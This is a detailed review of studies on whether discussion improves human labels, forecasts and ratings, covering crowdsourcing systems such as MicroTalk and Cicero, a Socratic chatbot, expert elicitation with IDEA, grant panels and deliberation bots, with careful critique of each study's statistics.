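Drapeau and colleagues therefore looked for workers who could tell good arguments from bad. They first tried questions from a law school admission test, which didn't work, and then a readability formula that estimates the school grade needed to understand a text. Workers whose explanations were consistently more complex than the median improved from 63% to 78% accuracy after reading counterarguments. With only these workers, the full system reached 77% accuracy on a budget of 40 cents a sentence and 84% at its best. Weighting votes by each worker's estimated reliability levelled off at about 64%. The budget covered pay for the three tasks but not recruiting and training people whom the filter then removed.

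The filter may not work in other projects. When Chen and colleagues tried it in pilots for Cicero, it removed many workers without improving quality.

MicroTalk's other limitation is that raters can't ask questions about a stored argument. Maya might be shown the argument, "It says his home in London, so he lived there." She has already noticed the word "home", and the argument doesn't address her idea about a rarely used flat, so she can only give in or ignore it.

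### Cicero: live argument with a partner

Cicero lets workers question each other's arguments. Chen and colleagues first rewrote the labelling rules as five short rules, with names that workers could cite, and trained workers on them. One worker, for instance, argued that "NonCountry" applied because Louisiana isn't a country, so holding office there doesn't show that someone lived there. To learn how to argue, workers also chose the best of several justifications for a label and were told why the others were worse, for example because they misapplied a rule or inferred too much from the sentence. Anyone who still failed the test questions could not continue.

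The remaining workers labelled all the sentences in their batch and wrote a justification for each label. The system then paired workers who disagreed about a sentence and opened a chat that began with their two justifications. Either partner could end the chat, even without agreement. Nobody discussed the same sentence with the same person twice, but a worker could discuss it with several people in turn. These repeated discussions give a lone dissenter more influence than a single conversation would, because a partner who is persuaded can then argue with workers who shared that partner's earlier view.

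In Maya's chat, her partner starts by pointing to the words "his home". She replies that it could be a flat he rarely used. The partner answers that the rule only requires more than a visit, not a main residence, and that people don't usually call a place they are visiting their home. This answers her objection, and she changes her label to yes. Later, the system can pair her with someone who still says no.

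Accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among the workers who chatted and by 6.8 points among those who only read stored arguments, a statistically significant difference. Both groups had training and began with similar accuracy. But the comparison group had only 12 people, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of live replies from that of meeting several partners.

The 6.8 points can't be compared directly with the 20% improvement that Drapeau and colleagues reported for the same basic method, because the two teams measured different things.

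| Comparison | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| MicroTalk: workers who only labelled (59%) and workers who did all three tasks (71%) | 12 points |
| MicroTalk: the same workers before (66%) and after (71%) reading counterarguments | 5 points |
| MicroTalk: workers with complex explanations before (63%) and after (78%) | 15 points |
| MicroTalk: ordinary workers who only labelled (58%) and workers with complex explanations after reconsidering (78%) | 20 points |
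| Cicero: the same workers before and after reading stored arguments | 6.8 points |
| Cicero: the same workers before and after live discussions | 16.7 points |

The 20% is most likely a relative figure, since a rise of 12 points from 59% is an increase of about a fifth. Drapeau and colleagues also highlight a 20-point rise, from 58% to 78%, but it compares ordinary workers with a selected group. Chen and colleagues measured only how far workers moved from their own first answers. On that measure, the original MicroTalk result is 5 points, so Chen and colleagues' rerun of the method did slightly better.

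Live discussion took far more time and money than reading stored arguments. Each discussion took an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time, much of it spent waiting for the partner to type, while reading a stored argument and reconsidering took about 14 seconds. Workers in Cicero had 7.7 discussions on average, at 50 cents each, and gained about 1.3 right answers out of the seven or eight in their batch. That is roughly $3 for each extra right answer. Workers in the comparison group read 16.8 arguments at 5 cents each and gained about 1.6 right answers out of 23, or roughly 54 cents for each. These figures exclude labelling, training and bonuses.

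However, when Chen and colleagues simulated spending more on the cheaper method, which uses stored arguments, accuracy levelled off about 5 points below what Cicero achieved once they had combined the workers' answers. They recommend argument only for the hardest or most important cases. For ordinary training data, they note, it may be better to buy a larger number of imperfect labels.

In the transcripts, workers who changed a relation label did so because an argument convinced them in 79% of cases and because they learned something about the rules in 18%. Many counterarguments were as inventive as the one about Bush leading another country. For example, when one worker pointed out that Erdogan's government belongs to Turkey, the partner suggested that the sentence might be about one of Turkey's allies. Workers who had discussed cases also did slightly better on new sentences, but the difference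 was not significant.

Chen and colleagues tested Cicero on a second task, based on the word game Codenames. Players see a list of words and choose the one that is related to a positive clue but not to any negative clue. For example, if the options are "business", "card" and "knot", the positive clues are "suit" and "tie", and the negative clues are "corporation" and "speed", the answer is "card", because "business" is related to "corporation" and a knot is a unit of speed. The real questions had seven to ten options, so a stored argument would need to refute up to nine alternatives, while a worker in a chat has to refute only the partner's choice.

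Twelve workers answered seven questions each, and accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, or from 56 right answers out of 84 to 83. The study had no comparison group, and workers earned an extra 25 cents for ending a discussion with the right answer. The right answers were also unusually easy to demonstrate, because Chen and colleagues had written each question to have one best answer and checked with expert testers that it was convincing. The result is close to what "truth wins" would predict.

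### A chatbot that asks questions

Live discussion requires people to be online at the same time, and they must be paid while they wait. Khadar and colleagues report that participants in the experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues spent up to four hours labelling and discussing ten cases. Their alternative needs only one person. They instructed Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024, to ask raters Socratic questions. They told it to ask for the rater's evidence, probe gaps in the reasoning and stay neutral, without using outside knowledge.

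Each of the 133 participants labelled one product review for sarcasm and one sentence for a relation. They had to send the chatbot at least two messages about each case and could then change their labels. The session took about 20 minutes. Participants changed 24% of their relation labels but only 6% of their sarcasm labels, which had no ground truth.

On the relation task, 64.79% of labels were correct after participants talked with the chatbot, compared with 48.86% after human discussion in the study by Schaekermann and colleagues. This is weaker evidence for the chatbot than the gap suggests, because the human figure comes from an experiment run seven years earlier, not from a randomly assigned group in Khadar and colleagues' study. The human figure also includes some individual labels that were never discussed because there was too little disagreement, and those labels were unlikely to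 change. The chatbot's participants also started ahead, with 53.52% of labels correct against 47.16%. Accuracy rose by 11.3 percentage points with the chatbot and 1.7 with human discussion.

The chatbot's percentages are also based on only 71 labels of 21 sentences with a known right answer. Converting the percentages back to counts gives the following results.

| Right answer | Labels | Correct before | Correct after |
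|---|---|---|---|
| Relation expressed | 26 | 18 | 17 |
| Relation not expressed | 45 | 20 | 29 |
| All sentences | 71 | 38 | 46 |

The improvement amounts to eight labels. The sample is small, so the margin of error on the final 64.79% is about 11 points in either direction. All of the improvement came from sentences that don't express the relation. Someone who answered "no" every time would have scored 63.4%, almost as much as the participants did after talking to the chatbot.

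The chatbot sometimes misstated the task, telling some participants that a sentence had to state the relation outright, although the rules also allow inferences. Such advice pushes people towards answering no, which was the right answer for most of these sentences. But a general drift towards no can't account for the whole improvement. Participants gave ten fewer yes answers after the conversations. If they had changed ten of their original 43 yes answers to no at random, they would have lost about four right answers and gained about six, for a net gain of two instead of the actual eight.

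Whether Maya corrects her label would depend on how good the chatbot's questions are. If it asks how a home differs from a place someone visits, she may reread the rule and find the answer her partner in Cicero gave her. If it tells her that the sentence never says he lived in London, she will keep the wrong label and feel surer of it.

The share of labels that participants were "very sure" about rose from 58% to 85% across both tasks, far more than accuracy rose on the relation task. In its most common type of message, the chatbot approved of the participant's reasoning, and one participant complained that it was possible to "steam roll the AI". A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes about the rules, but its encouragement could still raise people's confidence whether or not they were right. The study also doesn't show how many labels participants would have corrected just by taking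 a second look.

### When reading both sides didn't help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* that giving people the best case for each answer didn't help them choose the right one. Each question was about a long story and offered one right and one wrong answer. Freelance writers argued for each answer, using extracts from the story as evidence, and other writers rebutted each argument. The judges were the better-performing half of 32 freelancers who had taken part in a pilot. They had up to five minutes for each judgment, too little to read the whole story carefully.

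One question was about what an alien ship in a story mainly wanted to do with its human passengers. The right answer was to deliver them unharmed to its master, and the wrong answer was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want captives in good condition. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

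Judges chose correctly 72.8% of the time when they read arguments for both answers and 74.8% of the time when they saw only the extracts. Adding rebuttals didn't change the comparison, as judges who read them were correct 72.2% of the time. When Parrish and colleagues changed the pay to encourage judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments still had no significant effect. The arguments were of decent quality, with average ratings above 7 out of 10. But judges saw the extracts in both conditions, so the experiment measured only what arguments add to evidence people already have.

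In an early test of MicroTalk, Drapeau and colleagues also found that showing workers an argument for each label before they answered made them no more likely to choose the right one. But reading both sides can lead people to correct a wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues showed an argument for each answer to 50 people who had got the puzzle about Linda wrong, and 21 of them (42%) switched to the right one. This was a slightly higher share than when people read only the argument against their own answer.

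The most likely explanation is that readers could check the arguments about Linda themselves. Everything they needed was in three short sentences, and the argument for "cannot be determined" failed once they considered both possibilities. The judges of the alien story could check a claim that the story never mentions bounty hunters only by searching a text they had little time to read. They only partly met the last part of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions, since they might recognise a sound argument but couldn't confirm that its premises were true. Label disputes fall in between. The Litvinenko sentence is short and the rules are on the screen, but people still have to agree on how to apply them.

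The writers' motives also differed. In MicroTalk and Cicero, people argued for labels they had chosen themselves, so a rater who had understood the rules was usually on the right side. Parrish and colleagues assigned the sides. They paid rebuttal writers who argued for the right answer 20 cents for each judge who chose it, and those who argued for a wrong answer 75 cents for each judge who didn't choose the right one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* suggests that discussion improves performance when group members have common incentives but disagree about something. These writers were assigned to disagree, and half of them earned more by misleading the judge.

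Finally, the judges could not reply. A judge who doubted the point about bounty hunters could not ask the writer where the story supported it, whereas workers in Cicero could question their partners.

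## Running discussions of expert estimates and ratings

The judges of the alien story could have found the answer by reading the whole text, but experts who predict how many starfish divers will see on a reef, or whether a published finding will hold up in a new study, cannot look it up. Because nobody in the group can demonstrate that a forecast is right, discussion has to help in more modest ways, such as clearing up misreadings and bringing out evidence that only some members know. People who design methods for such questions therefore put a lot of effort into limiting the harm that discussion can do.

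### From Delphi to IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them, and the experts answer again. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. Since the experts don't know who gave which answer, they can't defer to a famous colleague, and they can change their estimates without embarrassment. But in the classic form, they can't question one another directly.

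The IDEA protocol puts a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. The name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, treat it as a modified Delphi and describe these steps:

1. *Investigate.* Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. In the full version, the expert also says how likely the range is to contain the truth.
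2. *Discuss.* The facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names. Members compare their readings of the question, explain their reasons and challenge one another's evidence.
3. *Estimate.* Each expert privately gives a second and final set of numbers.
4. *Aggregate.* The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, for instance by taking the mean.

Earlier research found that people are less overconfident when they state their own confidence in a range than when someone asks them for a range at a set confidence, such as 80%. But it is hard to compare one expert's 60% range with another's 90% range, so Hemming and colleagues rescaled every range to 80%. Suppose an expert's best guess is 40, and she is 60% sure that the truth lies between 30 and 60. The organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The distances grow from 10 and 20 to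 13.3 and 26.7, so the new range is 26.7 to 66.7. If the new range doesn't match what she believes, she can correct it in the second round.

The facilitator runs the discussion without steering it towards an answer. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) used facilitators who didn't know the right answers. They asked anyone who was confident they knew an outcome to stay out of that discussion. They drew out a range of opinions, prompted people to consider how things could have turned out otherwise, and kept each question to about half an hour, split between private work and discussion. The facilitator for Hemming and colleagues worked by email, collecting comments and sending them round once a day for ten days. She asked people with unusually low or high estimates to explain them, and clarified two questions after widely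 scattered answers suggested that people had understood them differently.

Experts give their second estimate privately because, if they had to announce it, they might follow whoever spoke first or stick to a position they had just defended in front of colleagues. Privacy also makes it easier to be partly persuaded. An expert who moves from 40% to 50% while the others settle near 70% still has doubts, and the mean reflects them. If the group had to agree on one number, those doubts could go unrecorded.

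### A worked forecast

Suppose four experts estimate the probability that a finding will replicate, meaning that a new study will find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. In the discussion, Expert B learns that the original study had 300 participants, not 30. Expert A accepts that the sample was large but finds the effect suspiciously big, and changes their estimate only a little. The finding then replicates, so the true value is 1.

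| Expert | First estimate | Second estimate | First squared error | Second squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.3600 | 0.2500 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.2500 | 0.1225 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.1600 | 0.0900 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.0900 | 0.0625 |
| Mean of the column | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.2150 | 0.1313 |

The squared error of the group's mean estimate falls from (1 − 0.55)², or 0.2025, to (1 − 0.65)², or 0.1225. The fall in the average individual error reduces the group's error by 0.084, while the loss of variance as the estimates move closer together adds back only 0.004.

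If the finding had failed to replicate, the same conversation would have raised the squared error of the mean from 0.3025 to 0.4225. Moving from 0.55 to 0.65 lowers the squared error by 0.08 if the finding replicates and raises it by 0.12 if it doesn't, so the move reduces the error on average only if more than 60% of such findings replicate. One forecast therefore can't show whether a discussion helped. Researchers average the squared errors over many yes-or-no questions to get a *Brier score*, which is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%.

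### Reputation as a guide to accuracy

Anonymous first estimates would be a poor idea if everyone knew who the best judge was and could safely follow them. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether experts can identify the best judges among themselves. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as public health, quarantine and frog biology. After brief introductions, participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they and each of the others would answer factual questions about their field. They then answered five to ten such questions, discussed the results and answered again.

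Participants largely agreed about who the experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 across the workshops, even where most people had just met. But these ratings were poor predictors of accuracy. Burgman and colleagues measured accuracy as distance from the truth, so a negative correlation means that people with higher ratings did better. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards, and none was statistically significant.

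Status may still help predict accuracy, since five of the six correlations after discussion were negative and each workshop was too small to detect a moderate relationship reliably. Weighted by the number of participants, the six correlations average about −0.18, which would mean that status accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in accuracy, too little to justify deferring to the most senior participant.

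Average accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops. In five, the group's average after discussion was about as good as the first answers of its most highly regarded member, or better. In the other, that member did slightly better. This comparison favours the group, because only the group's average had the benefit of the discussion.

### Starfish counts and replications

Hemming and colleagues asked about future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures, fish catches and coral bleaching. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups, and 58 completed both rounds. Thirteen of the 14 questions eventually had an answer they could score the estimates against.

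One question was how many crown-of-thorns starfish, a coral-eating species, observers would count per two-minute tow behind a boat. One participant had answered 60, apparently thinking of the percentage of coral cover, but realised the mistake during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. Another, who had thought the reef was closer to a different town, lowered their estimate to 4. The true figure was 0.14, so neither revised estimate was very close, but both were much closer than the originals.

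Wintle and colleagues randomly picked 25 people from those they had recruited for a 2019 workshop in Rotterdam and put them in five groups of five. Most were graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology. Each group judged the same 25 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, all of which other researchers had already tried to replicate. The average forecast ended up on the right side of 50% for 21 of the claims. Some participants may have known an outcome, since the researchers flagged possible prior knowledge in 22 of nearly 1,900 written comments.

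Wintle and colleagues report that 80% of individuals moved towards the correct answer, and compare this with 67% in the study by Hemming and colleagues. However, the 80% is a share of people, while the 67% is a share of changes to estimates. On the same measures, the share of changes that helped is almost identical in the two studies.

| | Reef estimates | Replication forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed both rounds | 58 | 25 |
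| Questions scored | 13 | 25 |
| Best estimates that a person changed | 3 (median) | 15 (mean) |
| Changes that brought the estimate closer to the truth | 67% (median person) | 68% (all changes) |
| People who were more accurate overall in the second round | 36 (62%) | 20 (80%) |

Of the 625 forecasts, 254 improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same, so the 80% doesn't mean that four out of five forecasts improved. The helpful changes averaged 13 percentage points and the harmful ones 11. Across all 625, the average movement was about 3 points towards the right answer. Individual Brier scores ranged from 0.127 to 0.251 before discussion, and the average fell by 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.04).

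The share of people who improve is hard to interpret without the size of the changes. If nine of ten experts move 1 point towards the truth and the tenth moves 30 points away, 90 per cent have improved, but the group's average error has grown by 2.1 points. The average error can also shrink when most people get slightly worse, if one person corrects a huge misreading. An average change alone doesn't show whether it came from many small corrections or one large one, such as a starfish count that fell from 60 to 0.6.

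Hemming and colleagues also checked whether the changes were big enough to matter. For starfish, they set the threshold at 0.22 per tow, the density at which an outbreak begins. The median improvement exceeded the question's threshold on ten of the 13 questions. The groups gained much less, because usually only one or two members changed their answer on each question. On an error scale where 0 is perfect, the median individual started at 0.042 and the median group at about 0.031, which fell to 0.027 after discussion. Most of the advantage over a lone expert therefore came from averaging, which requires no discussion. Discussion did make the groups' 80% ranges more trustworthy, raising the share that contained the truth from 69% to 77%.

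Neither study had a control group that answered twice without feedback or discussion, and Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that a second look alone might have produced the improvement. Comments from Wintle's participants make it likely that discussion contributed to the improvement. One participant lowered a forecast from 70% to 50% after the group pointed out a mismatch between the sample size and the reported statistics. Wintle and colleagues describe such clarification as the most common role of discussion. But another participant became more optimistic because other members knew more about the field and had some confidence in the study's design. That is a weaker reason to change a forecast, given what Burgman and colleagues found about status.

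### Sorting research papers into categories

Many ratings, unlike forecasts, can't be checked against a later outcome. In *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, Beher, Treml and Wintle (2025) applied ideas from expert elicitation to a literature review of conservation decisions. Beher had already coded all the papers. Four students then coded 21 of them on 23 variables, such as the type of threat to wildlife and whether the decision took costs into account, and all five raters discussed their differences.

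The first discussion took more than three hours for a single paper. Beher then began sending the raters a list of disagreements in advance so that they could correct obvious slips and find their evidence, which cut the time to about an hour per paper. As facilitator, she asked what in the text supported a code, whether another reading was possible and whether the group had treated similar cases the same way. She also reminded the raters that they didn't have to agree.

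Average agreement between Beher and the students rose from 45% to 88%. Most disagreements were mistakes, such as an unticked box, a wrong code number or an overlooked passage. Others came from fuzzy categories. For example, "mangroves" could count as a species, as trees or as an ecosystem. A few remained because the papers were vague. One paper mentioned waterbirds in its introduction without making clear whether they were part of the case study.

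The title refers to better validity as well as better agreement. A code is valid here if it matches what the coded paper contains, and the researchers measured validity by how often raters kept their original codes after hearing the others' evidence. Beher kept almost 90%, more than the students did on average, and the researchers took this to suggest that the codes for the rest of the collection were good.

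This is useful information about carelessness, but it doesn't independently test whether the codes are correct. If all five raters overlook the same sentence, nobody changes anything and the wrong code looks valid. If four raters talk the fifth out of a right answer, the change counts as the correction of an error. Beher also led the research and ran the discussions, so the students may have deferred to her more readily than she did to them. Better evidence would come from specialists who coded a sample without seeing the group's answers, or from a second group that discussed the same papers separately.

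### Hospital inspectors

Studies of inspection face a similar problem. England's Care Quality Commission sends teams to rate hospitals as outstanding, good, requiring improvement or inadequate in five areas, including safety and leadership. In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) asked inspectors to read ten short extracts from past reports, assign each to an area and rate it. The 286 inspectors who finished worked alone rather than in teams.

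Boyd and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. They estimated how reliable teams would be by combining the individual answers into simulated groups, mainly by majority vote.

| Judgment | Agreement between individuals | Agreement between simulated groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Which area an extract belongs to | 0.34 | 0.55 |
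| Which rating it deserves | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Boyd and colleagues conclude that groups are more reliable than individuals, but the members of these groups did not communicate, so the figures show the benefit of combining independent answers. The support for discussion comes from interviews and observations of real inspections, where teams met twice a day to compare notes. One team leader recalled disagreement on only one of 40 ratings. The observers also saw meetings with too little time, unequal participation and views that became more polarised.

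One dispute shows how discussion could have helped more. A department had three "never events", serious incidents that should never happen, in six months. One inspector couldn't see how anyone could call it good, while another praised its measures to prevent a repeat. The Commission's policy was to rate current quality, not recent efforts or trends, but some inspectors thought this was counterproductive and gave credit for improvement anyway. Inspectors could have used the meetings to bring out that difference and agree on one reading of the policy. The meetings also focused on ratings, although inspectors disagreed much more about which area a piece of evidence belonged to.

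### Grant panels that disagree with one another

Researchers can give the same cases to several groups to learn whether a group's agreement reflects the material or just the group. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) did this with grant applications in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*. They put 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health on four panels that imitated the agency's own. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 cancer research applications.

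In each panel, three assigned reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then discussed only the half with the best average scores. After each discussion, the assigned reviewers announced their final scores aloud. The other members then scored privately, but were expected under the rules to stay within the announced range or tell the group if they went outside it.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Before discussion | Assigned reviewers afterwards | Whole panel afterwards |
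|---|---|---|---|
| Within panels, all applications at the start | 0.090 | 0.553 | 0.665 |
| Within panels, discussed applications only | −0.224 | 0.553 | 0.665 |
| Between panels, all applications at the start | 0.231 | 0.095 | −0.052 |
| Between panels, discussed applications only | −0.012 | 0.095 | −0.052 |

Agreement within panels rose sharply, although the rule about staying in range must account for some of the whole-panel figure. For the discussed applications alone, agreement between panels was about what chance would produce, both before and after discussion. The apparent fall in agreement between panels from 0.231 to −0.052 compares different sets of applications, since the first number includes weak ones that the panels later dropped. It is therefore safer to conclude that discussion failed to bring the panels together than that it drove them apart.

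Pier and colleagues have one other piece of evidence that discussion drove the panels apart. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the panels' highest and lowest scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). This comparison uses the same applications before and after discussion, but panels discussed an application only if its first scores were good, which kept their starting averages close together. Some of the increase could have occurred simply because the final scores had no such limit.

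Two panels gave one application, which the researchers call "Molloy", different final scores, although the assigned reviewers in each panel started with an average of 3.0. In the first panel, all three reviewers had moved to 4 by the end of the discussion. The chair then remarked that the concerns they had raised were serious and that 4 was a very favourable score. One reviewer switched to 5, and the other two immediately followed. That panel's final score was 5.0, while the other panel's was 3.0.

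The chair's comment may have been fair. The scoring guide doesn't specify whether "serious concerns" deserve a 4 or a 5, so each panel has to work out what the numbers mean. Pier and colleagues counted 15 times that someone challenged another person's score in this way, including the remark in the paper's title. Panels with more of these challenges also had more score changes. Four panels are too few to show that the challenges caused the changes, but the Molloy discussion shows that one remark can change three scores at once when scoring is public.

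In an earlier experiment, which Pier and colleagues summarise, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that both assessed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. Here too, panel discussion did not make the reviewers' assessments more reliable.

Discussion may also change few funding decisions relative to its cost. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates from some studies that it moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. The figure can be much higher when new kinds of reviewers join a panel. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, includes a funder that had patients and other stakeholders assess proposals alongside scientists. Only 13 of the 25 best-scoring proposals after the second phase had been in the top 25 after the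 first. Scores also seemed to converge after discussion, but the study had no comparison group, and the change in ranking could have come from the new members' own opinions as well as from what they said in the discussion.

Grant reviewers sometimes largely agree before they discuss a proposal. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* analysed a large set of applications to a European Union scheme in which about three experts assess each proposal and then hold a consensus meeting. Their independent scores already agreed closely with one another and with the score after the meeting, so there was little disagreement for discussion to resolve. The scheme assigned each proposal to only one group, so we can't tell from these data whether a different group would have reached the same score.

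### Agreement without an answer key

When ground truth exists, agreement between panels matters less because researchers can check which panel was right. Hemming and colleagues, for example, could compare every group's starfish estimate with the count. Nobody knows the true score of a grant application, so people can easily mistake a panel's unanimity for evidence that its score is correct.

Suppose two panels of three reviewers score the same application, and each panel starts with scores of 2, 3 and 4. After discussion, one panel gives three 2s and the other gives three 4s. The reviewers within each panel now agree perfectly, but the panels' averages, which were both 3 before the discussion, are 2 points apart. The applicant's chances therefore depend on which panel got the application. Someone who saw only one panel would think the discussion had been a complete success.

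Averaging independent scores reduces the variation between panels. Suppose reviewers' scores for an application have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average of three independent scores then varies from panel to panel with a standard deviation of 1.5/√3, or about 0.87, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If each panel instead adopts the view of one randomly chosen member, the standard deviation is still 1.5. This is why Boyd's simulated groups agreed with one another more than individuals did, while real panels that talk may not. Discussion can make up for the lost averaging if it brings out facts that any panel would recognise as important, such as a fatal flaw in an experiment, but not if members only follow a confident colleague or settle on a meaning for a score of 4 that other panels don't share.

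A project without ground truth can test for this by giving a sample of its cases to two groups that have no contact. It should compare the groups' answers before and after discussion on the same cases, which avoids the problem with 0.231. If agreement rises within groups but not between them, the final labels depend partly on who was in each group. Averaging the answers of several groups would reduce the influence of any one group but would require more discussions.

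Pier and colleagues suggest giving all panels a few standard applications to score, so they start with a common idea of what each number means, or moving reviewers between groups. Either might make the panels' scores more similar. But panels can agree because they share a prejudice, for example in favour of safe projects or famous universities, and scoring the same examples could spread that prejudice to all of them.

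## Getting a wider range of contributions and a better discussion

A panel can discuss only what its members bring up. If one grant reviewer notices that a proposal is unusually original but keeps quiet, the others can't weigh the point, even if they all agree on what each score means. Researchers have tried to broaden discussions by giving them fixed stages, prompting quiet members, supplying arguments that nobody has made and helping people examine their own views before they meet. Most of these experiments come from research on public debate. Participants discussed policies and moral dilemmas instead of labels, and the researchers assessed how varied, well reasoned or fair the discussions were.

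### DebateBot: fixed stages and prompts to quiet members

In *Moderator Chatbot for Deliberative Discussion*, Kim, Eun and colleagues (2021) ran group chats on Telegram with a program called DebateBot. The researchers could switch its two features on separately. With *structure*, members spend two minutes writing down their reasons, share their opinions in turn, discuss freely for ten minutes and then settle on a group answer. With *facilitation*, the program asks silent members by name for their opinions. Later it counts everyone's words and asks the person with the fewest for further reasons. It can't judge the replies, so it would thank someone even for a meaningless one.

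Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 64 people, in 12 groups of five or six, to discussions with both features, one or neither. Each group discussed two dilemmas. In one, the brakes of a self-driving car fail, and it can either hit five pedestrians or swerve and kill its driver. In the other, an AI asks a researcher not to restart it, saying that it has feelings. One member submitted the group's consensus on each dilemma, and everyone then answered again in private.

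| | Neither feature | Structure only | Facilitation only | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers that matched the group's consensus | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 25 of 34 (73.5%) | 30 of 32 (93.8%) |
| Unevenness of contributions | 0.142 | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.069 |
| Vocabulary diversity | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Perceived deliberative quality, from 1 to 7 | 4.13 | 5.31 | 4.75 | 5.34 |

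Unevenness is the standard deviation of how much each member wrote per second, so a lower figure means more equal contributions. Vocabulary diversity is the number of different meaningful word units a group used, divided by the group's size and the length of the discussion.

Structured discussion was associated with a wider vocabulary and higher perceived deliberative quality, and facilitation with more even contributions. Members answered 54 of DebateBot's 59 prompts, but groups that received prompts didn't write significantly more in total. More even contributions don't clearly help in rating tasks, since Schaekermann and colleagues found that equal contribution predicted fewer resolved cases and less correct resolutions.

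In groups with neither feature, more than a third of the private answers contradicted the consensus their group had just submitted. Anyone who saw only the group's answer would have missed this dissent. In groups with both features, only two of 32 private answers contradicted the consensus.

A match doesn't show that the discussion persuaded anyone, though. In one of the groups with both features, everyone agreed about one dilemma before discussing it, and the group quickly submitted an answer without considering the other side. If all its members' private answers matched, as seems likely, leaving those answers out would lower the 93.8% only to between 92% and 93%. But each condition had just three groups, so a few differences in groups' initial opinions could change the results a lot.

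The small number of groups also makes the statistics less convincing than they look. The 32 responses from groups with both features came from 16 people who each answered twice, and those people had spent the session talking to one another. The significance test (p = 0.016) nevertheless treats all 128 responses in the experiment as independent. A standard correction divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

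where m is the number of responses per group and ρ is the correlation between responses from the same group. Here m averages 10.7. If ρ is only 0.1, the divisor is 1.97, so the 128 responses carry about as much information as 65 independent ones, and p rises to about 0.16. Nobody knows the true correlation, but people who have just negotiated a joint answer could easily be that similar. DebateBot may well help groups reach a consensus that their members privately accept, but it would take a larger experiment to establish this.

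For vocabulary, Kim and colleagues did compare whole groups, and the difference between structured and unstructured discussions was barely significant (p = 0.042). But a wider vocabulary doesn't necessarily mean a wider range of ideas. "The car must protect the pedestrians" and "The vehicle should save the people crossing" express the same idea in different words. "The driver chose the car, so the car must protect the driver" and "The driver chose the car, so the driver must accept the risk" share most of their words but make opposite arguments. A group can also widen its vocabulary by going off topic. There were only 24 discussions, so someone could have read the transcripts and counted the distinct reasons.

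Kim and colleagues measured perceived deliberative quality with three survey items, which asked participants to rate whether they had backed up their arguments with evidence, recognised the values behind other views and found it hard to weigh the pros and cons. In structured discussions, people had to write out their reasons in advance, so a higher rating for evidence may partly mean that they had followed the instructions. The difference was highly significant when Kim and colleagues analysed participants individually, but not when they compared group averages.

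### ArgumentBot: supplying what nobody has said

DebateBot can draw out only what the members already think. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested a program called ArgumentBot that adds arguments from outside the group. They surveyed 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society about using AI in healthcare and compiled nearly 40 arguments from the answers. Groups of four or five people in the UK then spent ten minutes in a chat room discussing whether healthcare should use AI.

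After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with the list. It randomly picked an argument missing from the conversation and posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered", followed by a short explanation. Participants didn't have to reply. The program always appeared as "Alex", but the researchers varied the label after the name. They removed its messages before counting how many distinct arguments each group made. The first experiment had 1,786 participants and the second 2,611.

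| How the program appeared | Arguments per group, first experiment | Arguments per group, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | Not tested | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | Not tested | 16.6 |

The increase was most reliable when Alex appeared as a moderator. The number of arguments per participant rose with the plain "Alex" label in the first experiment but not in the second. Telling people that Alex was an AI made no significant difference.

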